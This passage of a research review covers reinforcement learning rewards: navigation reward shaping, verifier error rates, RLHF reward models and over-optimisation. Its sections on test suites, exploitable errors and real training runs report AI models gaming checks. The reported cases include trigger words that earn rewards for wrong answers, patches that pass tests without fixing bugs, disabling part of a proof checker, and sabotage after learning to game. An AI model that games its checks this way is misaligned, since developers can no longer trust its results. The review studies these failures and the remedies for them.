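- progress, the increase in D / (D + d), where d is the remaining distance and D is the distance at the start
- discovery, which pays for bringing new objects relevant to the task into view, up to a limit.

If the goal is 10 metres away, the progress score starts at 0.5, rises to 0.67 when 5 metres remain, and reaches 1 at the goal. The second half of the route therefore adds twice as much to the score as the first.

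Walking back and forth adds nothing to this term, because the gains and losses cancel. But an attempt that ends 5 metres from the goal has a higher total reward than one that ends where it started. Exact potential-based shaping would remove that difference. Because ZeroVLN's algorithm, RLOO, compares only total rewards, groups in which every attempt fails would then provide no training signal. Huang and colleagues gave up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged to keep this signal.

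Reinforcement learning raised ZeroVLN's success rate to 52.7% on R2R-CE and 51.4% on RxR-CE, but its routes were often inefficient. NaVILA, one of the two systems trained on examples, succeeded less often on R2R-CE but scored 41.8 for success weighted by path length, compared with 29.2 for ZeroVLN.

Huang and colleagues removed one term of the reward at a time to find out which ones mattered. Without the arrival term, performance fell severely, and the agent reached the goal area much less often. Without the success term, it still reached the goal area but often failed to finish the task. Removing either the progress or the discovery term made training weaker or less stable. The arrival term is a yes-or-no check on a milestone and does not measure distance.

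Partial credit also caused trouble in one version of the algorithm, which computed a separate advantage for each round of interaction instead of one for the whole attempt. The agent visited the goal area more often, but its success rate declined during training. A decision that brought the agent to the goal could earn credit even if it later wandered off.

Because the experiment removed only one term at a time, it doesn't show how well ZeroVLN would have learned from success alone.

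### Does the starting pass rate decide?

Partial credit may help mainly when full successes are rare, as suggested earlier for programs and puzzles. That would also reconcile the results of these two systems, since SimpleVLN, the system from Hong and colleagues, started reinforcement learning at 65.4% on R2R-CE, while ZeroVLN started at 17.0%.

If SimpleVLN had the same pass rate on every task, only about 0.02% of groups of eight attempts would have no successes. ZeroVLN solved 43.5% of its test tasks at least once in four attempts, so it failed all four attempts on the other 56.5%. On tasks of similar difficulty, between 32% and 56.5% of its groups of eight would have no successes, depending on how much the pass rate varied between tasks. A reward for success alone would therefore have provided no signal for a large share of tasks. It would still have provided one for many others, so a low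 starting pass rate doesn't prove that ZeroVLN needed the extra reward terms.

*Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to one task at a time. The agent first makes one trial run. If it succeeds, the agent makes three more attempts and learns from all four by GRPO, with a reward that combines success, efficiency and remaining distance. If it fails, the system rewinds to the last good point on the route and shows the agent the correct way from there. The approach took about a quarter of DAgger's computing time, but success on R2R-CE rose only from 57.0% to 57.6%. Corrections without GRPO had already reached 57.2%, and the gain is too small to show much about which reward works best.

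Other results don't fit the explanation. Zhao and colleagues used distance credit although their agent already succeeded in 50% to 60% of tasks, depending on how often it stopped to reason. They report no run without distance credit, so it may not have been necessary. On Khabibullaev and Dandekar's wall task, untrained agents learned well from the basic reward, on a grid small enough for them to reach the goal by chance. On the lava task, most of the attempts that timed out never found the opening, and shortest-path credit helped. An agent's pass rate at the start may therefore matter less than what it can find by exploring during training.

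*NaviMaster* (Luo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared graded and binary distance rewards more directly. Its model chooses a point in an image, either a place to walk to or a button to press. The graded reward falls steadily from 1 for an exact hit to 0 at 200 pixels away, while the binary reward is 1 within 20 pixels and 0 beyond. The graded reward led to faster learning and better results. But it also gave credit over a much wider area, so part of its advantage may have come from the looser threshold. The task was also to choose one point at a time, with a known right answer, rather than to complete a whole route.

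SimpleVLN and ZeroVLN differ in so many other ways that the contrast between them can't settle the question.

| | SimpleVLN | ZeroVLN |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters, plus an action expert |
| Supervised navigation training | Demonstrations and corrections | Action expert only |
| What the model produces | Short sequences of moves | Requests in words |
| Algorithm | DAPO | RLOO |
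| Attempts per task | 16 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning steps | 40 | 200 |
| Success on R2R-CE | 65.4% to 73.8% | 17.0% to 52.7% |

A fair test would take copies of one model saved at different stages of imitation training and train each with and without distance credit, using the same number of attempts. Hong and colleagues already have suitable versions of Qwen3-VL 4B, with success rates of 53.6%, 57.9% and 65.4% on R2R-CE, but they report reinforcement learning only from the strongest.

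## How often the checks are wrong, and what that does to training

The results so far mostly assume that each attempt was graded correctly. This is reasonable in navigation, because a simulator records exactly where the agent stopped. Checks for mathematics and code depend on an answer key, a set of tests or a formal statement that someone wrote, and any of these can be wrong or incomplete.

A verifier can accept wrong attempts (false positives) or reject right ones (false negatives). Precision and recall are standard measures of how common these errors are. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are right, and recall is the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts.

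### Answer matchers

An answer matcher finds the final answer in the text, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the stored answer. It can fail if the model writes its answer where the matcher doesn't look, the conversion misses an equivalent form, or the stored answer is wrong.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used matchers on problems from four mathematics training sets. They used GPT-4o to label the answers, after confirming that it almost always agreed with human annotators. Precision was at least 0.99 for every matcher, so an accepted answer was nearly always correct. But average recall was between 0.86 and 0.93, so the matchers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58.

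One problem in the study was to count the points where the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross, if no three meet at the same point. The stored answer was C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four corners. The matcher rejected the model's answer, n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, even though the two expressions are equal. Recall, the share of correct answers the matcher accepted, was lower for stronger models because they solve more of the complex problems whose answers can take many forms.

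A checker's settings also affect how often it is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the originals. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect.

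A matcher also does not check how the model reached its answer, as in the sum of primes example. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar problem on a logic benchmark. The task is to find a general rule that explains some labelled examples, but the checker tests only the labels. Models trained with RLVR often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

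### Test suites

Test suites more often make the opposite mistake of accepting incorrect code, as with the function that passed all three Fibonacci tests but was wrong for nearly every other input. Partial credit doesn't prevent this, because it counts the same tests.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied whether incorrect fixes could pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, saw the bug report, the tests and part of the correct fix, and tried to write a change that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing change and the correct fix on further inputs to see whether they behaved differently.

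On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), a change that behaved differently from the correct fix still passed the tests. The first version of the study counted 14 tasks (28.6%), and Gupta and Joshi quote 28.5%. But on three of those 14 tasks, the only changes that passed were copies of the correct fix.

The rate depends heavily on the attacking model. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. It succeeded on 32.0% when it couldn't see the correct fix, which a policy in training couldn't see either. Behaving differently from that fix isn't always wrong, since a bug can have several valid fixes. When Sonnet 5.5 could see part of the fix, its changes behaved differently on an input described in the bug report for only 21.8% of tasks.

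These figures show what the tests allow, not how often models exploit it. Rajan also examined programs that had passed their tests when models submitted them in ordinary use.

| Source of the accepted programs | Programs checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, training data for a coding agent | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym, training data for another agent | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces, training data from Nvidia | 384 | 2.3% |
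| DeepSWE leaderboard, five top models | 1,344 | 0.9% |

Language models made the final judgements, and no person labelled the cases. For SWE-smith, the rate is 6.4% if two model reviewers must agree and 10.5% if one is enough.

Tests can also reject correct programs, for example by requiring a function name that the task never mentions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Asking a language model to write better tests can make this problem worse. When Rajan tried it, 65 of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix.

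### Proof checkers and model judges

Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verifies every step, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning fails. But it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and someone must first translate the problem into that statement. Suppose a problem asks for a property of all primes between 24 and 30, and the translator types 28 instead of 30. There are no primes between 24 and 28, so any claim about all of them is true and trivial to prove.

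Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were trivially true and others were impossible to prove. The software around the proof can also have gaps. In one of Rajan's tests, an attacking model got a proof accepted by turning off part of Lean's checking.

Language models can recognise equivalent answers that a rule misses, but they tend to accept too many wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on the MATH-500 benchmark in which a rule rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In another study, however, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

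### What random errors do

Suppose a verifier accepts each wrong attempt with probability a and rejects each right attempt with probability b, whatever the attempt looks like. A right attempt then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b,

which statisticians call Youden's index. If the policy's pass rate is p, its average reward is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + Jp.

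Since a is constant, the gradient of this reward is J∇p. The errors therefore multiply the gradient by J, and as long as J is positive, the gradient still points towards a higher pass rate.

If a check accepts 10% of wrong attempts (a = 0.1) and rejects 30% of right ones (b = 0.3), then J = 1 − a − b = 0.6. When the policy solves a task one time in ten, 7% of its attempts are right and accepted, and 9% are wrong and accepted, so more than half of the rewarded attempts are wrong. Training still improves the policy on average, because a right attempt is seven times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one.

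GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change. In this example, with large groups, its signal falls to 49% of the error-free value instead of 60%.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts from this model that training succeeds when J is positive, makes no progress when J is zero and makes the policy worse when J is negative. To test this, they took a 3-billion-parameter language model with an initial pass rate of about 12.8% on Python problems and trained it on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, flipping verdicts at random. They averaged each result over five runs.

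| J | Wrong programs accepted (a) | Right programs rejected (b) | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results follow the predicted order, but in the two runs with J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, probably because they made the signal noisier. At the starting pass rate, about 83% of rewarded programs were wrong when the verifier accepted 70% of wrong programs, whereas none were wrong when its only errors were rejecting correct programs.

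Rad and colleagues argue that when J is positive, errors change how fast a model learns but not the level it finally reaches. Their runs were too short to confirm this. Even in their theory, it doesn't hold when training penalises drift from the starting model. Errors weaken the reward signal, so it balances the penalty at a lower pass rate, and longer training doesn't close the gap.

Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

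### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A policy can't learn to cause random errors in the check, because nothing in an attempt makes them more likely. But many real errors are systematic, meaning they depend on some feature of the attempt. Training makes accepted behaviour more common, so the policy can learn to produce a feature that reliably earns a reward.

Suppose a verifier accepts every attempt that contains a certain word and judges all other attempts correctly. If the policy solves 20% of its tasks when it doesn't use the word, an attempt with the word earns 1, while an attempt without it earns 0.2 on average. If 5% of wrong attempts contain the word at first, the false positive rate a is 0.05 and J, the true positive rate minus a, is 0.95, so the verifier looks excellent. Once training has led the policy to use the word in every attempt, a is 1 and J is zero.

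In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors like this to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps and measured the models' true pass@1 on 500 new problems.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
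| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two trigger words had different effects because the models associated them with different behaviour. With "Certainly", a model began its answer with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Once every attempt contained the word, all the attempts in a group earned a reward of 1 and learning stalled. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like code and made up the result. Training then reinforced this usually wrong way of answering, and the model lost its initial ability to do the arithmetic.

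Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation by training OLMo3-7B separately on 51 three-word trigger phrases. They measured how common each phrase was at the start and whether the attempts containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases that went with worse attempts tended to cause collapse. Phrases that went with better attempts usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases that went with worse attempts mostly did no harm, because the policy used them less and less.

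The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how training will turn out. In another test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers than the checker that allowed them on both sides, but it harmed the models more, especially OLMo3-7B.

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. This works only if the checker still accepts correct answers in some form. If it rejects every answer in a subject, the model can't learn anything about that subject from the reward.

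### Gaming in real training runs

Huang and colleagues saw a policy find an error in its verifier on its own. They combined an answer matcher with a small language model that rechecked the answers the matcher rejected. Fine-tuning the model for this job improved its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the reward rose sharply while the share of answers that were actually correct fell. The policy had learned that the fine-tuned verifier would often accept a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text. The version without fine-tuning caused no such collapse, although it was also easy to fool in separate tests.

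Verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were generally easier to fool than those that give only the verdict. In a further run with a verdict-only verifier, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the true score.

Policies don't exploit every false positive. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a model on short Python exercises with incomplete tests. The tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The amount of reward for wrong programs didn't grow over 800 training steps.

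A policy is more likely to game a check when it can access the answer or change the check itself. *Avalon-M1* (2026), on reinforcement learning from collective rewards, reports that its developers audited their training environments before the run but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during it. Some environments revealed hidden test names or the official solution, and others contained impossible tasks. The count includes fixes for ordinary faults, so it doesn't measure how often the models cheated.

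*Avalon-M1* also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models that learned to game coding tasks went on to misbehave more broadly, including by sabotage. Other evidence is more reassuring. Rajan found few wrong programs among the leaderboard submissions, and a model that tried to fool the graders of 61 science tasks failed on all of them.

### When random rewards seem to work

If a coin toss decides the reward, right and wrong attempts are equally likely to earn it, so J is zero and training should achieve nothing. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports in its conference abstract that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

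Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12 before the rule takes effect, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. On average, the rule therefore favours what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this includes code-style reasoning, which works well on these problems.

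*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that the model's training data already included the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

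The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several papers, including this one, with official and standardised results and found discrepancies. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues reported that a meaningless prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% without training. Some of the apparent gain in reasoning could therefore come from a change in how the model responds to the prompt.

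None of these explanations covers all the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether clipping can provide a useful signal. Gupta and Joshi report that the paper found gains in models outside the Qwen family. The paper suggests that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that might be rewarded by chance.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using two versions of OLMo-2 saved shortly before and after the model began a later stage of pretraining. They trained both versions on the same stored attempts with the same random rewards, so neither could benefit from producing better answers. The later version still improved more. When each version trained on its own attempts instead, the later one gained 13.7 percentage points on average over 16 runs, while the earlier one gained 2.9.

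These gains appeared on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers can't explain them. The gains also varied widely. When trained on the earlier version's attempts, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They conclude that training can bring out an ability the model already has but rarely uses, even when the reward contains no information about the answers.

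Most likely, several causes contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and the test. A higher score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier. A control run with random rewards, scored on new problems, would show how much of the improvement depends on correct verdicts.

### Remedies, and the errors they address

If a developer knows the error rates, a simple formula can correct for random errors:

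corrected reward = (r − a) / J,

where r is the verdict, 1 or 0. In the earlier example, with a = 0.1 and J = 0.6, an accepted attempt counts as 1.5 and a rejected one as −0.17. Right attempts then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The smaller J is, the more this correction magnifies noise. It has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

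When a matcher rejects right answers, the usual remedy is to have a language model check the answers it rejects. The matcher's acceptances are almost always correct, so they don't need a second check. Huang and colleagues found that rechecking the rejections raised the average benchmark score from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by 25.7%. The language model also introduces false positives.

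Tests added to an incomplete test suite also need checking. Rajan found that a language model judged new tests to have repaired seven of eight faulty tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan then accepted a new test only if the correct fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

The table compares these remedies with two others, using results from Huang and colleagues, Rajan, Egashira and colleagues, and Gupta and Joshi's review.

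| Remedy | Error it was tested on | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for known error rates | Right answers rejected for their format | Score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 | Failed when the answer key contained the model's own mistakes |
| Second opinion on rejections | Right answers rejected by a matcher | 57.3%, compared with 55.0% | The policy may learn to fool the second model |
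| Better tests | Wrong programs accepted | Caught 290 of 324 wrong fixes | No test of the effect on training |
| Training a judge on known tricks | Meaningless output accepted | Prevented all eight collapses | Newly found tricks still worked 9% to 31% of the time |
| Perfect checker on some steps | Trigger words and near misses | Largely prevented plateaus when used every tenth step | Preventing collapse took every second step |

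Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used Qwen, so the evidence relies heavily on one family of models.

Occasionally using a perfect checker doesn't necessarily stop the policy from producing the trigger. In most of the runs by Egashira and colleagues, the policy kept producing it in every attempt. It learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic, so the faulty checker accepted every attempt and only the steps with the perfect checker provided a training signal.

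## How this differs from a reward learned from human preferences

Even a faulty checker is based on a definition of success, such as an answer of 77 or a program that passes its tests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant for requests without one. People compare outputs, a network learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the network's predictions. The same training algorithms work with both kinds of reward, so the important differences are in the reward.

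### From comparisons to a reward

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard procedure, which produced the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's outputs, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

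The developers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model altered to produce a single number for each output. It learns from the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores of two outputs into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises −log P for the choices people actually made, which pushes the preferred output's score above the other's.

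Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions. Zero therefore has no meaning of its own, and OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero. People compared only outputs for the same prompt, so the formula would fit equally well with a different shift for each prompt. This means an answer that scores 1.2 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 0.4 on another.

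In the last step, the policy trains to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, y is the output, r is the reward model's score, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the output. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of preference-training methods, used β = 0.05. With that value, an output that the policy has made 100 times as likely loses 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23.

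According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. With a better reward model, a weaker penalty may be enough. In the experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, lowering β to 0.0325 helped runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models but not runs with smaller ones.

### The two rewards compared

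| | Reward learned from preferences | Binary check |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the verdict | A network fitted to people's comparisons | A rule applied to the result |
| Range of values | Any number | 1 or 0 |
| Meaning of zero | None, because developers choose where it lies | The attempt failed |
| Cost per label | Human time for every comparison, but little for each later score | Little per attempt, once someone has supplied the answer or tests |
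| Typical error | High scores for features that often accompany good answers, such as length | Rejecting unusual forms of a right answer, or accepting programs with untested faults |
| Role of the penalty | Keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable | Limits drift, but the rule doesn't depend on it |
| Repeated use of the same tasks | Gives the policy more chances to exploit the same errors | Useful while a task still produces both successes and failures |

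Labels from people are also inconsistent. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, where tossing a coin would give 50%.

The penalty can be loose when a rule supplies the reward, as it was for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rule-based rewards alone. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a β of 0.001 for this model, though this isn't directly comparable with 0.05 because the rewards have different scales. The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's movement without tying it to its starting point.

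Lambert notes that binary rewards permit hundreds of passes over the same tasks, but not every training run makes that many. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps amounted to only 1.6 passes over its questions.

### Four attempts at the same task

Suppose a reward model scores four attempts at 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3. Subtracting their mean, 0.55, gives advantages of 0.65, 0.35, −0.15 and −0.85. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce the first two attempts and less likely to produce the others.

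If the task is to add up the primes below 20 and all four answers are wrong, a binary check gives each one a reward of zero, so every advantage is zero. A reward model still ranks the attempts, and training reinforces the top-ranked one, which may be a near miss or just as wrong as the rest but better presented.

GRPO can increase the influence of a meaningless ranking. It divides the advantages above by their standard deviation, 0.57, which gives 1.14, 0.62, −0.26 and −1.50. Scores of 0.012, 0.009, 0.004 and −0.003 would give the same result, even though the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would be almost evenly split between any two attempts with those scores.

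The reward model's ranking is useful when all four answers are right. A binary check gives each one a score of 1, which again provides no signal to learn from, but a reward model can still score the clearest explanation highest.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

A policy can raise its score from the reward model while its outputs get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this develops. Having people judge outputs throughout the experiment would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label which output in each of 100,000 pairs it scored higher. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

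They then optimised outputs against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. One method was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

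- best-of-n: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2 and falls back to zero at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

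Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equal in variance. Then, on average, half of any increase in the proxy score is a real improvement, so the true score rises more slowly but never falls. A fall requires errors that get worse as outputs become more unusual. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

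The experiment also can't capture errors from any difference between the choices people make and what they want, because the gold model defines what is good.

### What later studies found

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The study varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, then tested best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 outputs for each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score grew roughly in proportion to √log M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%.

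Their theory explains why more data helps so slowly. In a simplified model, the true rewards of possible outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the best of many random draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If a fraction p of outputs is relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed

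σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, the data limit the gain to 3.6 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit only to 4.2. Allowing K to grow much beyond log(pM) therefore adds risk without raising the limit.

This bound sets an upper limit but doesn't predict a decline. The experiments also used preferences from the gold model, and they selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model instead of testing a policy during training.

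Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods.

Researchers disagree about whether a fall is unavoidable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work that found it inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an inaccurate reward model doesn't always cause a fall. For example, a model that adds the same constant to every true score still ranks the outputs perfectly, even though every score is wrong. The damage depends on whether training favours outputs that the model overrates.

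### How far a fixed rule escapes the problem

Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, writes that most training on mathematics and code doesn't use a learned reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation in these domains. DeepSeek's experience partly supports this. The developers used preference rewards in only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps, and its pass@1 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The two runs used different tasks and starting models, so they aren't a controlled comparison.

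A reward model extrapolates from the outputs in its training data, so it may become less reliable as the policy changes. A program that checks whether the final answer is 77 works equally well however unusual the surrounding text is. A binary reward also has a maximum, which every correct attempt receives, whereas a learned score can usually go higher.

Neither property makes a check safe. The trigger words described earlier earned the maximum reward for wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi also report a case in which training with a fixed checker for logic problems followed the familiar pattern, with the training reward and the true reward diverging from about step 250.

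Policies don't always learn to exploit a learned judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias. According to Gupta and Joshi, the researchers built eight biases into judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never exploited the other two.

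The two kinds of reward therefore differ in degree. With either, the risk depends on which bad outputs score well and how easily the policy can find them. An explicit rule usually rewards fewer bad outputs, and a developer who finds one can often fix the rule directly. A reward model has to be retrained, which DeepSeek cites as a further reason to avoid neural reward models in reasoning tasks.

### Rewards that combine both approaches

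Trained verifiers that answer yes or no have features of both kinds of reward. The form of their output may matter less than whether they have a correct answer to compare with the response. DeepSeek's reward model for creative writing had no such answer, so it had to judge the response itself. But according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, a reward model also scored questions with a known answer in free-form text, where it only had to decide whether the response matched that answer.

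DeepSeek-R1 combined several kinds of reward in its last stage of reinforcement learning:

- Rules scored reasoning tasks.
- A helpfulness model, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, scored general requests. DeepSeek-V3 chose the better response in each pair, so the preferences came from a model. The developers asked it four times per pair, varied the order, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses to reduce bias towards long answers.
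- A safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. It learned from separate labels instead of comparisons.

Rubric rewards mix the two approaches within a single score. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and a language model judges whether the answer meets each one. If all the criteria describe desirable features, the reward is

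R = (w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + … + w_n g_n) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n),

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and g_k is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first two criteria earns 0.8. Each verdict is binary, but the total is graded and depends on a learned judge.

### A better judge and an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, to supply the reward in one run and a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in the other. A panel of three leading models from different companies, which played no part in training, checked the results.

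Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had just begun to receive credit for. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. They also compared the policy's answers before and after training, using judges that rated quality from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
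| Wrong new credits, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
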